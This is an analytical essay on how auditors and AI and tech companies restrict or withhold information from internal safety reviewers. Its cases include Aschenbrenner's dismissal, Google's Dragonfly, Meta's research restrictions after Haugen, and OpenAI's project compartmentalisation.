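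Being firm doesn't have to damage a relationship. *Auditor-Client Disagreements and Independence* (2014) asked experienced auditors to recall disputes with clients' managers. In most of the disputes where the auditor conceded nothing, the relationship was unaffected or grew stronger. This is good evidence for Askell's view that someone can hold up a project and still be welcome afterwards. But these accounts come from the auditors, who may not know what a manager stopped telling them, and people tend to remember their own firmness favorably.

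Being predictable may help a checker be firm without seeming hostile. Eric Wilson, an internal auditor interviewed by the Institute of Internal Auditors, tries to make people less defensive by explaining at the start of an audit what the auditors do and what the business does. A safety tester could tell a product team in advance what results would make the tester oppose a launch, and who would hear about it. But the explanation could make people more guarded, as with the qualified promise in Singer's interviews.

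### When access is bought with silence

Earning trust takes time, which safety teams often lack, and it can also change what a checker does with the information. *How Higher Performance on Client Service Affects Auditors’ Willingness* (Ricci, 2017) describes a long-standing concern among regulators and academics that auditors who want to satisfy a client will accept accounting they should have challenged. Ricci points out that auditors have other ways to satisfy clients. Consideration of the kind Hatfield and colleagues studied is presumably one of them.

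Some auditors don't question clients further even when they sense something is wrong. The University of Florida (2025) describes research on clients who answer slowly, send disorganised evidence, make themselves hard to reach or behave aggressively. Young auditors find this suspicious but are anxious about following it up, and experienced managers know this and exploit it. A safety tester who needs an engineer's goodwill has another reason not to ask about a missing result.

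Roussy (2013) interviewed 42 experienced internal auditors in Quebec's public administration for *Internal auditors' roles*. Regulators expected them to act as watchdogs, but the auditors saw themselves as helpers who guided the organisation and supported its performance, and as protectors who shielded the top manager and kept secrets. They believed they should put the top manager ahead of the audit committee's members. Roussy calls their idea of independence "grey".

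These auditors kept secrets, so they evidently had some access to sensitive information. The top manager benefited from that access much more than the audit committee did. The interviews include no comparison with auditors who told the committee everything, so they don't establish that the auditors' silence was why people confided in them. Auditors whose careers depend on a top manager may also protect that manager even if they learn nothing in return.

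Discretion is easy to confuse with silence. A tester who warns an engineer before writing a report, and leaves the engineer's name out of it, is being discreet, and whoever can stop the launch still learns about the danger. If the tester leaves out the danger to stay on good terms, the company loses the information that the tester's access was supposed to provide.

The temptation to overlook problems is strong because a tester can always justify it as a way to keep the influence needed to fix later ones. Suppose attending next year's meetings would let a tester fix 10 equally serious problems, and objecting now carries a 30% chance of losing the invitation. Objecting would then mean an expected loss of three fixes, so the tester will overlook any problem less serious than three of those combined. The same calculation applies the following year, so a tester could keep putting off objections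 for a whole career.

Askell's account leaves this possibility open, because she did not say how often she had delayed or stopped a launch. If a checker has never held anything up, colleagues can't easily tell whether they trust her because her judgement is good or because she doesn't get in their way. A company could look at what its best-connected safety staff have changed. If they attended every planning meeting for two years and no launch was ever changed or delayed, either all the launches were fine or the staff were invited on the understanding that they wouldn't object.

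Companies can also discourage objections without excluding anyone outright. Beth Barnes mentioned a range of informal pressures in a statement that Mowshowitz reprints. In the mildest cases, a company is a little less keen to collaborate on research or enforces its confidentiality rules more strictly. In the most severe, it dismisses the critic's collaborators or lies to its employees about the critic's conduct. The milder pressures give a researcher very little to complain about, but a researcher who notices them may speak up less without being asked to.

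### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. In June 2024 he described his dismissal in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. OpenAI disputes part of his account.

Aschenbrenner said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its models or key technical secrets. He shared it with a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly said it was helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that the leadership was very unhappy, apparently because the board had pressed them about security. Human resources gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board.

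Aschenbrenner said that in spring 2024 a lawyer questioned him about his views on AI progress and the government's role in it. The lawyer also asked what he did when the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company. Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who had not signed the staff letter calling on the board to resign. OpenAI searched his digital records and then dismissed him for leaking.

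The alleged leak was a different document, a set of ideas about future safety and security measures that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had first removed a sensitive detail and that staff shared ideas this way all the time. By his account, the company told him that it would have given him only a warning for this document if it had not already warned him over the memo.

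Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reported that OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. A month later, OpenAI answered the New York Times, whose story appears in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). A spokesperson said the company appreciated the concerns the employee had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". CryptoSlate quotes another part of the reply, in which OpenAI rejected his description of its security and said it had told the board about the incident before he joined.

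The two sides may have been talking about different incidents. The New York Times described a hacker who broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. If Aschenbrenner joined after the board had heard about that break-in, it can't be the incident that followed his memo. According to a footnote in the interview transcript, an earlier link there pointed to the wrong incident. So OpenAI's remark about informing the board does little to contradict his account, but its denial that his concerns led to his dismissal contradicts it directly. No public document settles whether they did. The quoted replies do not mention the warning or the questions about loyalty.

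If his account of the warning is accurate, the company punished him for telling its own board something the board had a right to know. Sharing the memo with the board was enough to make the leadership suspicious, even without disclosure to outsiders. Patel suggested in the interview that a defender of OpenAI might say the employee had bypassed the normal chain of command, but Patel found it odd for a company to treat its own board as an adversary. The later dispute involved an alleged leak to three outsiders, so fear of external disclosure may have contributed to the dismissal, though it doesn't explain the warning.

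Who read Aschenbrenner's memo seems to have mattered more than his tone. He admitted that he had probably not been at his most diplomatic, but the leaders who read the memo early on mostly liked it, and the anger came after it reached the board. However, the security incident in between had also made the memo more embarrassing.

He described the leadership's reaction but did not say whether engineers told him less afterwards. A warning like this one could easily affect what they share. An engineer who hears that management doubts a tester's loyalty may conclude that helping the tester looks disloyal too, even if the tester never disclosed anything.

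The loyalty question also covered the whole superalignment team. If leaders judge safety staff as a group, a tester who has never gone over anyone's head can lose invitations because a teammate did. A personal reputation for being reasonable, like Askell's, would then protect someone only partly.

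## How Google, Meta and AI companies restricted information

Google, Meta and OpenAI have all limited what their own staff could see of sensitive work, and people who worked there have described how. Managers can withhold far more than an engineer who distrusts a safety tester and keeps quiet about one result. For instance, they can close a discussion forum to most of the company or hold a planning meeting without telling the reviewers.

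These cases bear on Joshua Achiam's prediction only if fear of disclosure led managers to restrict what people in oversight roles could see. Restrictions that followed a leak may have been a response to it, while earlier ones need another explanation, which could be fear of a future leak.

### Google's search engine for China

In 2016 Google executives began discussing a search engine that would obey Chinese censorship, and engineers started building a prototype early the next year. The project, called Dragonfly, would have blocked terms such as "human rights" and linked people's searches to their phone numbers. Four people who worked on it spoke to the news site The Intercept for *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project*. Only Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who had spent 14 years at Google, gave his name. Google had asked him in January 2017 to produce Dragonfly's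 privacy review.

Google's legal, privacy and security teams normally review every new product before launch. According to Zunger, Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's business in China, wanted this review to be a formality. The reviewers planned to check whether hackers could break into the system and whether Chinese users would control their own data. Zunger recalled Beaumont replying, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions."

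The four people said Beaumont and other executives then shut members of the privacy and security teams out of key meetings. Zunger and his colleagues still finished a report of more than a dozen pages, in which they warned that the authorities would expect Google to work as part of China's system of policing and surveillance. Zunger planned to discuss it with the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and other leaders. The meeting was postponed several times, then took place in late June 2017 without Zunger or the security team. Nobody had told them about it, which Zunger believed was deliberate.

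Google also limited what people wrote down and whom they could talk to. Two sources said leaders often discussed Dragonfly only aloud and took no notes in high-level meetings, to reduce the paper trail. Beaumont discouraged the project's teams from talking to each other except through his staff. Managers told some employees that they could lose their jobs for discussing Dragonfly with colleagues who weren't working on it. *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project* (Gallagher, 2018) estimates that only about 300 of Google's 88,000 employees worked on the project.

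One current employee said the leaders' "biggest fear was that internal opposition would slow our operations". The same employee said the leaders also wanted to stop leaks from spreading through the company. Another source said Beaumont wanted most people to learn of Dragonfly only on launch day, so that nobody inside or outside Google could resist it. Fear of publicity therefore played some part in the secrecy.

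Concern about leaks does little to explain why the reviewers were excluded from the meeting, though. The privacy and security teams on the project had six to eight people between them, and they already knew what Dragonfly was. Hundreds of other employees also knew about the project, so excluding the reviewers could hardly prevent a leak. It did stop them from objecting in front of the chief executive. The exclusion also came more than a year before the project became public in August 2018.

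The leak gave the privacy team information that its colleagues had withheld. The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* reports that Dragonfly engineers had been studying what people in China searched for on 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google owned, to help work out which websites to block. Privacy staff should have reviewed this use of the data, but they learned of it from the press. They confronted the executives in charge, and Google stopped the engineers from using the data. Two sources said this effectively ended the project.

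The privacy team evidently had enough power to stop the work once it knew what the engineers were doing, although the public outcry over Dragonfly may have strengthened its position. A better right of access might have helped the team act sooner. At least one engineer needed a digital key to collect the searches, and Google could have required a privacy reviewer's approval before issuing one.

Google declined to answer questions for the first article, and Beaumont did not respond. Caesar Sengupta, a Google vice president, wrote on Twitter that there was "no sidelining of privacy and security" and praised Beaumont's integrity. Gallagher, who reported the story, points out that Sengupta mentioned working on Dragonfly but left out his leading role in it. Zunger wasn't neutral either, since he said he would probably have resigned in protest if another job had not come up first. But three colleagues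 supported Zunger's account of Beaumont's attitude, and Sengupta did not explain in his denial why the reviewers missed the June meeting.

### Facebook after Frances Haugen

Facebook tightened access to internal information after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed company documents. Haugen had worked in Integrity, the division responsible for making the social network safer, and left in 2021 with thousands of internal documents. These became the basis for a Wall Street Journal series, and she also gave documents to Congress and the SEC. Some contained research suggesting that Instagram, which Facebook owns, made some girls feel worse about their bodies.

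That October, Facebook told employees it would restrict who could read internal discussion groups on subjects such as platform safety and elections. According to Fox Business' *Facebook restricts employee access to some internal discussion groups*, the company said leaks made its teams less effective and could put employees working on sensitive subjects at risk. *Facebook makes internal forums private amid leaking scandal* (Smith, 2021) quotes an engineering director's announcement that leaks about Integrity had increased in recent months and often took the work out of context.

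Most of the people who lost access worked outside Meta's safety division, Integrity. *Meta goes into lockdown* (Heath, 2021), an article for The Verge, describes a new system called the Integrity Umbrella, a list of Integrity's staff of just over 6,000 and some people from related departments. Anyone on the list could join the division's private groups automatically, while other employees had to request access on a form.

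Several employees pointed out that this would not have stopped Haugen, because she worked in Integrity when she collected the documents. The company had more than 68,000 employees, so the change could have cut a group's potential readers by about 90%. The risk of a leak fell by less than that, because the people who kept access worked on safety every day and were probably the most likely to find a document alarming and leak it.

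Facebook could not easily have excluded its safety staff from the groups, because the groups existed for their work. A product team, by contrast, can hold its planning meeting without a safety tester. Facebook's decision to keep its safety staff in the groups therefore doesn't show that a company will keep trusting such staff after one of them leaks.

The new rules mainly reduced what other employees could learn from safety staff. A senior engineer who had worked both inside and outside Integrity objected that the rest of the company already understood the division's work poorly. The rules could eventually reduce what safety staff hear, too, because an engineer who has never read about a type of abuse is less likely to recognise it in a new product and report it. Most of the dozens of comments Heath read on the announcement opposed the change, and several employees expected it to cause more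 leaks.

Andrew Bosworth, whom the company had recently promoted to chief technology officer, defended closed groups in a memo to staff. The company had grown so much, he argued, that employees kept coming across posts they lacked the background to understand. Members of a closed group already shared that background, so they could write without explaining everything. Anyone with a good reason could still ask for access. Bosworth thought it would be much worse if everything stayed open and nobody talked.

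The sharing inequality somewhat supports this argument. An engineer has less to fear from posting a worrying result to 6,000 colleagues than to 68,000, so closing a forum could lead people to tell the safety team more. Heath gives no evidence on whether this happened.

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that month, also restricted the safety staff's own research. Its legal and communications staff withdrew two talks from an internal research conference because the talks might leak. One was about how researchers can cope when their employer constantly gets bad press. Ten of the 70 talks that went ahead had to pass a second, stricter review. Senior leaders asked for Integrity reports to go through another review before researchers shared them, even in private groups. Some projects also needed approval from more managers before work began. Integrity's staff could still join those groups but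 had to wait longer for some of the research.

It is unclear how much of this Haugen caused. A company spokesperson said Facebook had been planning the changes to the groups for months, and Bosworth said they were not a response to a specific leak. But other employees had disclosed information before Haugen did, so Facebook could have planned the changes before her disclosures and still have been reacting to leaks. Heath concluded that the scandals had at least accelerated the change.

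Facebook became more secretive when employees disclosed documents, including to newspapers, although the SEC's rules do not protect disclosures to newspapers. A new right to disclose did not cause the change. Federal law had protected people who reported securities violations to the SEC since long before 2021, and Facebook had been unusually open with its staff for much of that time. Managers may pay little attention to a legal right to disclose until somebody discloses something, whether or not the law protects that disclosure.

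### Meta's research on virtual reality

In September 2025, six current and former Meta researchers accused the company of suppressing research on the safety of its products. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee. Sattizahn worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024 and Savage from 2019 to 2023, and both moved to its virtual reality division in early 2022. There they studied what happened to people who wore Meta's headsets, many of whom were children.

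Sattizahn (2025) said in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* that Meta responded to Haugen by taking control of every stage of research. Researchers on sensitive subjects had to show a company lawyer their plans, data and reports. Meta decided which topics they could study and which questions and methods they could use. It also softened or removed findings, had recordings and notes destroyed, and kept some studies from other teams. At the hearing, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026), he said he could no longer take safety data to colleagues who needed it.

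Savage (2025) gave a similar account in *Statement of Cayce Savage*. Meta assigned her a lawyer who reviewed all her work, and the company told her not to investigate what kinds of harm children experienced in virtual reality. Scrutiny tightened so much that she doubted she could have published her early 2022 reports if she had written them a year later. Researchers were told that the new rules would protect them from becoming part of any future "leaks".

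Some colleagues kept sharing information in secret. In *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (2025), her written answers to senators, Savage described a Facebook researcher who gave her a thorough document on the bullying of children. The researcher asked her not to pass it on or tell anyone where she got it. Both worked for the same company on similar problems, and neither was trying to disclose anything to outsiders.

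In one of Sattizahn's surveys, 44% of virtual reality users reported harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. Harm had caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men. Sattizahn said Meta then removed the questions about emotional and psychological harm from his research because it considered the answers too risky to know. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he recalled that a company lawyer agreed the change was ridiculous but said they had to make it.

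Without the survey questions, nobody can tell whether a later safety feature reduced the 47%. Even if Meta restored the questions years later, users could not reliably report how they had felt in the meantime. If Meta had only closed a forum, the survey results would still exist, and a safety team could request them or a regulator or court could demand them.

| Restriction | What remains | How a safety team could recover the information |
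|---|---|---|
| Closed discussion group | The original report | Request access |
| Softened report | Usually the data behind it | Analyse the data again |
| Deleted recordings and notes | The researchers' memories | Ask them, if they still work there |
| Study or question never approved | Nothing | Run the study later, without the earlier figures |

Missing evidence also weakens a safety team in an argument with a product team. A proposed safety feature would clearly take time and money, and Sattizahn said researchers often lacked the data to justify it. A product manager can then truthfully say that nothing proves the feature is necessary. Neither a right of access nor a right to disclose can help, because the researcher has only a suspicion to report.

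### Meta's denial

A Meta spokesperson quoted by Fox News called the accusations "nonsense" and said they relied on internal documents selected to create a false story. The company said it had never completely banned research with young people and had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, on subjects including youth safety and well-being. It told the Washington Post that lawyers gave advice but never edited results, and that research leaders decided which studies to pursue. Meta said its changes after Haugen were meant to make research accurate and useful for product decisions.

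Some of this does not answer the complaint, because the six researchers had not alleged a complete ban. Sattizahn pointed out that he and the others had conducted many of the studies Meta was counting. Savage added that a study Meta approved might never take place. Her project on identifying users' ages passed formal review, but the company cancelled it. Meta said that research leaders dropped it because other age checks and parental controls were already under way. Savage replied that Meta had released those parental controls before it approved the project.

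Meta and the researchers contradict each other about whether lawyers edited findings. The researchers gave Congress thousands of pages of documents and sworn statements, which makes their account hard to dismiss, but they also had reasons to be critical of the company. Senator Chuck Grassley said at the hearing that Meta had dismissed Sattizahn six months after he raised concerns about children's privacy. Grassley (2026) later asked Meta to respond by 5 August to allegations that it was still retaliating against whistleblowers. Researchers satisfied with the company's lawyers would have had little reason to join the disclosure.

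Privacy law may explain one of the deletions. While interviewing a mother in Germany, the team heard that children under the minimum age had received sexual demands in virtual reality. Sattizahn said Meta ordered the evidence erased. Meta said any such deletion would have been to comply with laws on data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. The researchers replied that they had not interviewed the young child or recorded anything identifying, and that the mother had consented. A cautious lawyer might still have advised deletion, but children's privacy laws would not explain why Meta stopped asking women whether harm had distressed them.

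Meta also had reasons unrelated to leaks for avoiding evidence. Savage said that if the company acknowledged its underage users, the law would require it to remove them, which would reduce the user numbers it reported to shareholders. Courts and regulators can demand internal documents even if every employee stays silent. A right to disclose makes a damaging study more likely to reach outsiders, but a company that wants to deny knowing about a problem would have a motive to avoid the study even without that right.

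The change after 2021 is also hard to measure from these two careers. Both researchers moved to virtual reality soon after Haugen's disclosure, so some of what they noticed could have been a difference between divisions. But Savage heard similar complaints from researchers on other products, including Instagram, and Heath had reported extra reviews of Integrity research in November 2021, before either researcher moved. It is therefore fairly clear that Meta tightened control of safety research after the leak, even if the worst examples also had other causes.

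Achiam expected product staff to leave safety staff out of their meetings, but at Meta, lawyers and management restricted what the safety researchers could discover for themselves. An AI company that feared disclosure could do the same to its testers. It might keep inviting them to every launch meeting but refuse to let them test whether a model helps people make weapons.

### Closed projects at OpenAI

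OpenAI has also restricted internal information, but reportedly mainly to prevent theft by competitors and foreign governments. It compartmentalises projects so that employees see only the work they have permission to see. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* calls this "information tenting" and says that only people formally "read in" to a project can discuss it. The Decoder gives the example of o1, a model OpenAI was developing in 2024 under the name Strawberry.

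SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that OpenAI sped up its security measures after DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of using OpenAI's models to train it. The restrictions on o1 came earlier, in the same year as the letter asking for a right to warn, so going by the dates alone, they could have been a reaction to the letter. But the other measures suggest that OpenAI was trying to prevent theft. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that OpenAI keeps its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet. This protects a model from hackers but doesn't stop an employee from describing a danger to a reporter.

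It is unclear whether OpenAI routinely gives its safety staff access to these projects. At least some of them must get it eventually, because somebody has to test a model before release. A tester who gets access two weeks before launch can examine the finished model but has missed months of decisions about how to build it. Maginative also quotes a person who told the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing", though OpenAI has since refined the system. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the company could have given a tester one result from each of ten projects only by revealing all ten in full.

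Much of OpenAI's work stayed widely visible inside the company despite these measures. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the company's practices, who said that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work because most of the code was in one place. OpenAI responded that it keeps much of its most sensitive work separately under strict controls. Both accounts could be true if the company restricted access to its most valuable projects and left the rest open.

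Employees had been warning about weak security since before ChatGPT came out in 2022, and Leopold Aschenbrenner made the same complaint in a 2023 memo to the board. People who worry about dangerous models have good reasons to want tighter security, since a thief could run a stolen model without safeguards, but the restrictions they ask for could later limit their own access.

The pressure to restrict access further is growing. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, the engineer had also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The amount of material inside a company used to offer some protection because a spy had to know where to look, but AI agents can now search through it. In August an OpenAI executive had already moved a quarter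 of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one source.

OpenAI could protect its projects from theft and keep its safety staff informed by giving a small group of testers standing access, as Facebook's list did for Integrity. Adding eight testers to a project with 300 people would increase the number who could leak it by less than 3%. However, if the same eight people had access to every secret project, they would be obvious targets for a foreign intelligence service. The company might reasonably give them test results and planning documents but withhold the files needed to copy a model.

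OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 over the handling of information, not theft. The researchers warned that the dismissals could have a "chilling" effect on employees, according to *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026).

OpenAI has not said it will share less with the safety staff who remain after the three dismissals, but this could happen informally. An engineer who read the company's statement might decide that sharing information with safety staff is risky, and a tester might stop asking for sensitive results to avoid having to account for them later. These reports concern only OpenAI, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind may handle access differently.

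### What the order of events can show

The companies restricted different people for different reasons.

| Case | Main fear | Effect on oversight staff | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, from 2017 | Opposition inside the company | Missed key meetings and were not told about some data | Before the leak |
| Facebook, 2021 | Leaks | Kept their discussion groups but faced more reviews | After several leaks |
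| Meta, 2021 to 2025 | Leaks, regulators and legal liability | Could not collect or keep some evidence | Mostly after Haugen |
| OpenAI, from 2024 | Theft by rivals and foreign states | Unclear | Began before DeepSeek's release, then accelerated |

These cases can't show how much a protected right to disclose would change what colleagues share with safety staff, because none of them compares a company whose safety staff had that right with a similar company whose staff did not. But Dragonfly shows that managers may exclude reviewers mainly to avoid opposition, and Facebook's explanation for closing its groups shows that disclosures can make a company more secretive, as Achiam feared.

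Haugen's disclosure was also much larger than any SB 53 would protect. She took thousands of documents, and many reached the press, while SB 53 covers reports to officials and people inside the company. A manager who learned that a tester had sent one confidential report to the Attorney General might react less strongly than Facebook did. But the manager might also react more strongly towards that tester, since closing a forum to the other 60,000 employees would not prevent another report.

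The public knows about most of these restrictions because employees talked to journalists or Congress. These cases would therefore not include a company that quietly excluded its safety staff if all its employees stayed silent. They also would not include a company that gave its safety staff a right to disclose and noticed no change in what colleagues told them, because few journalists would write about that.
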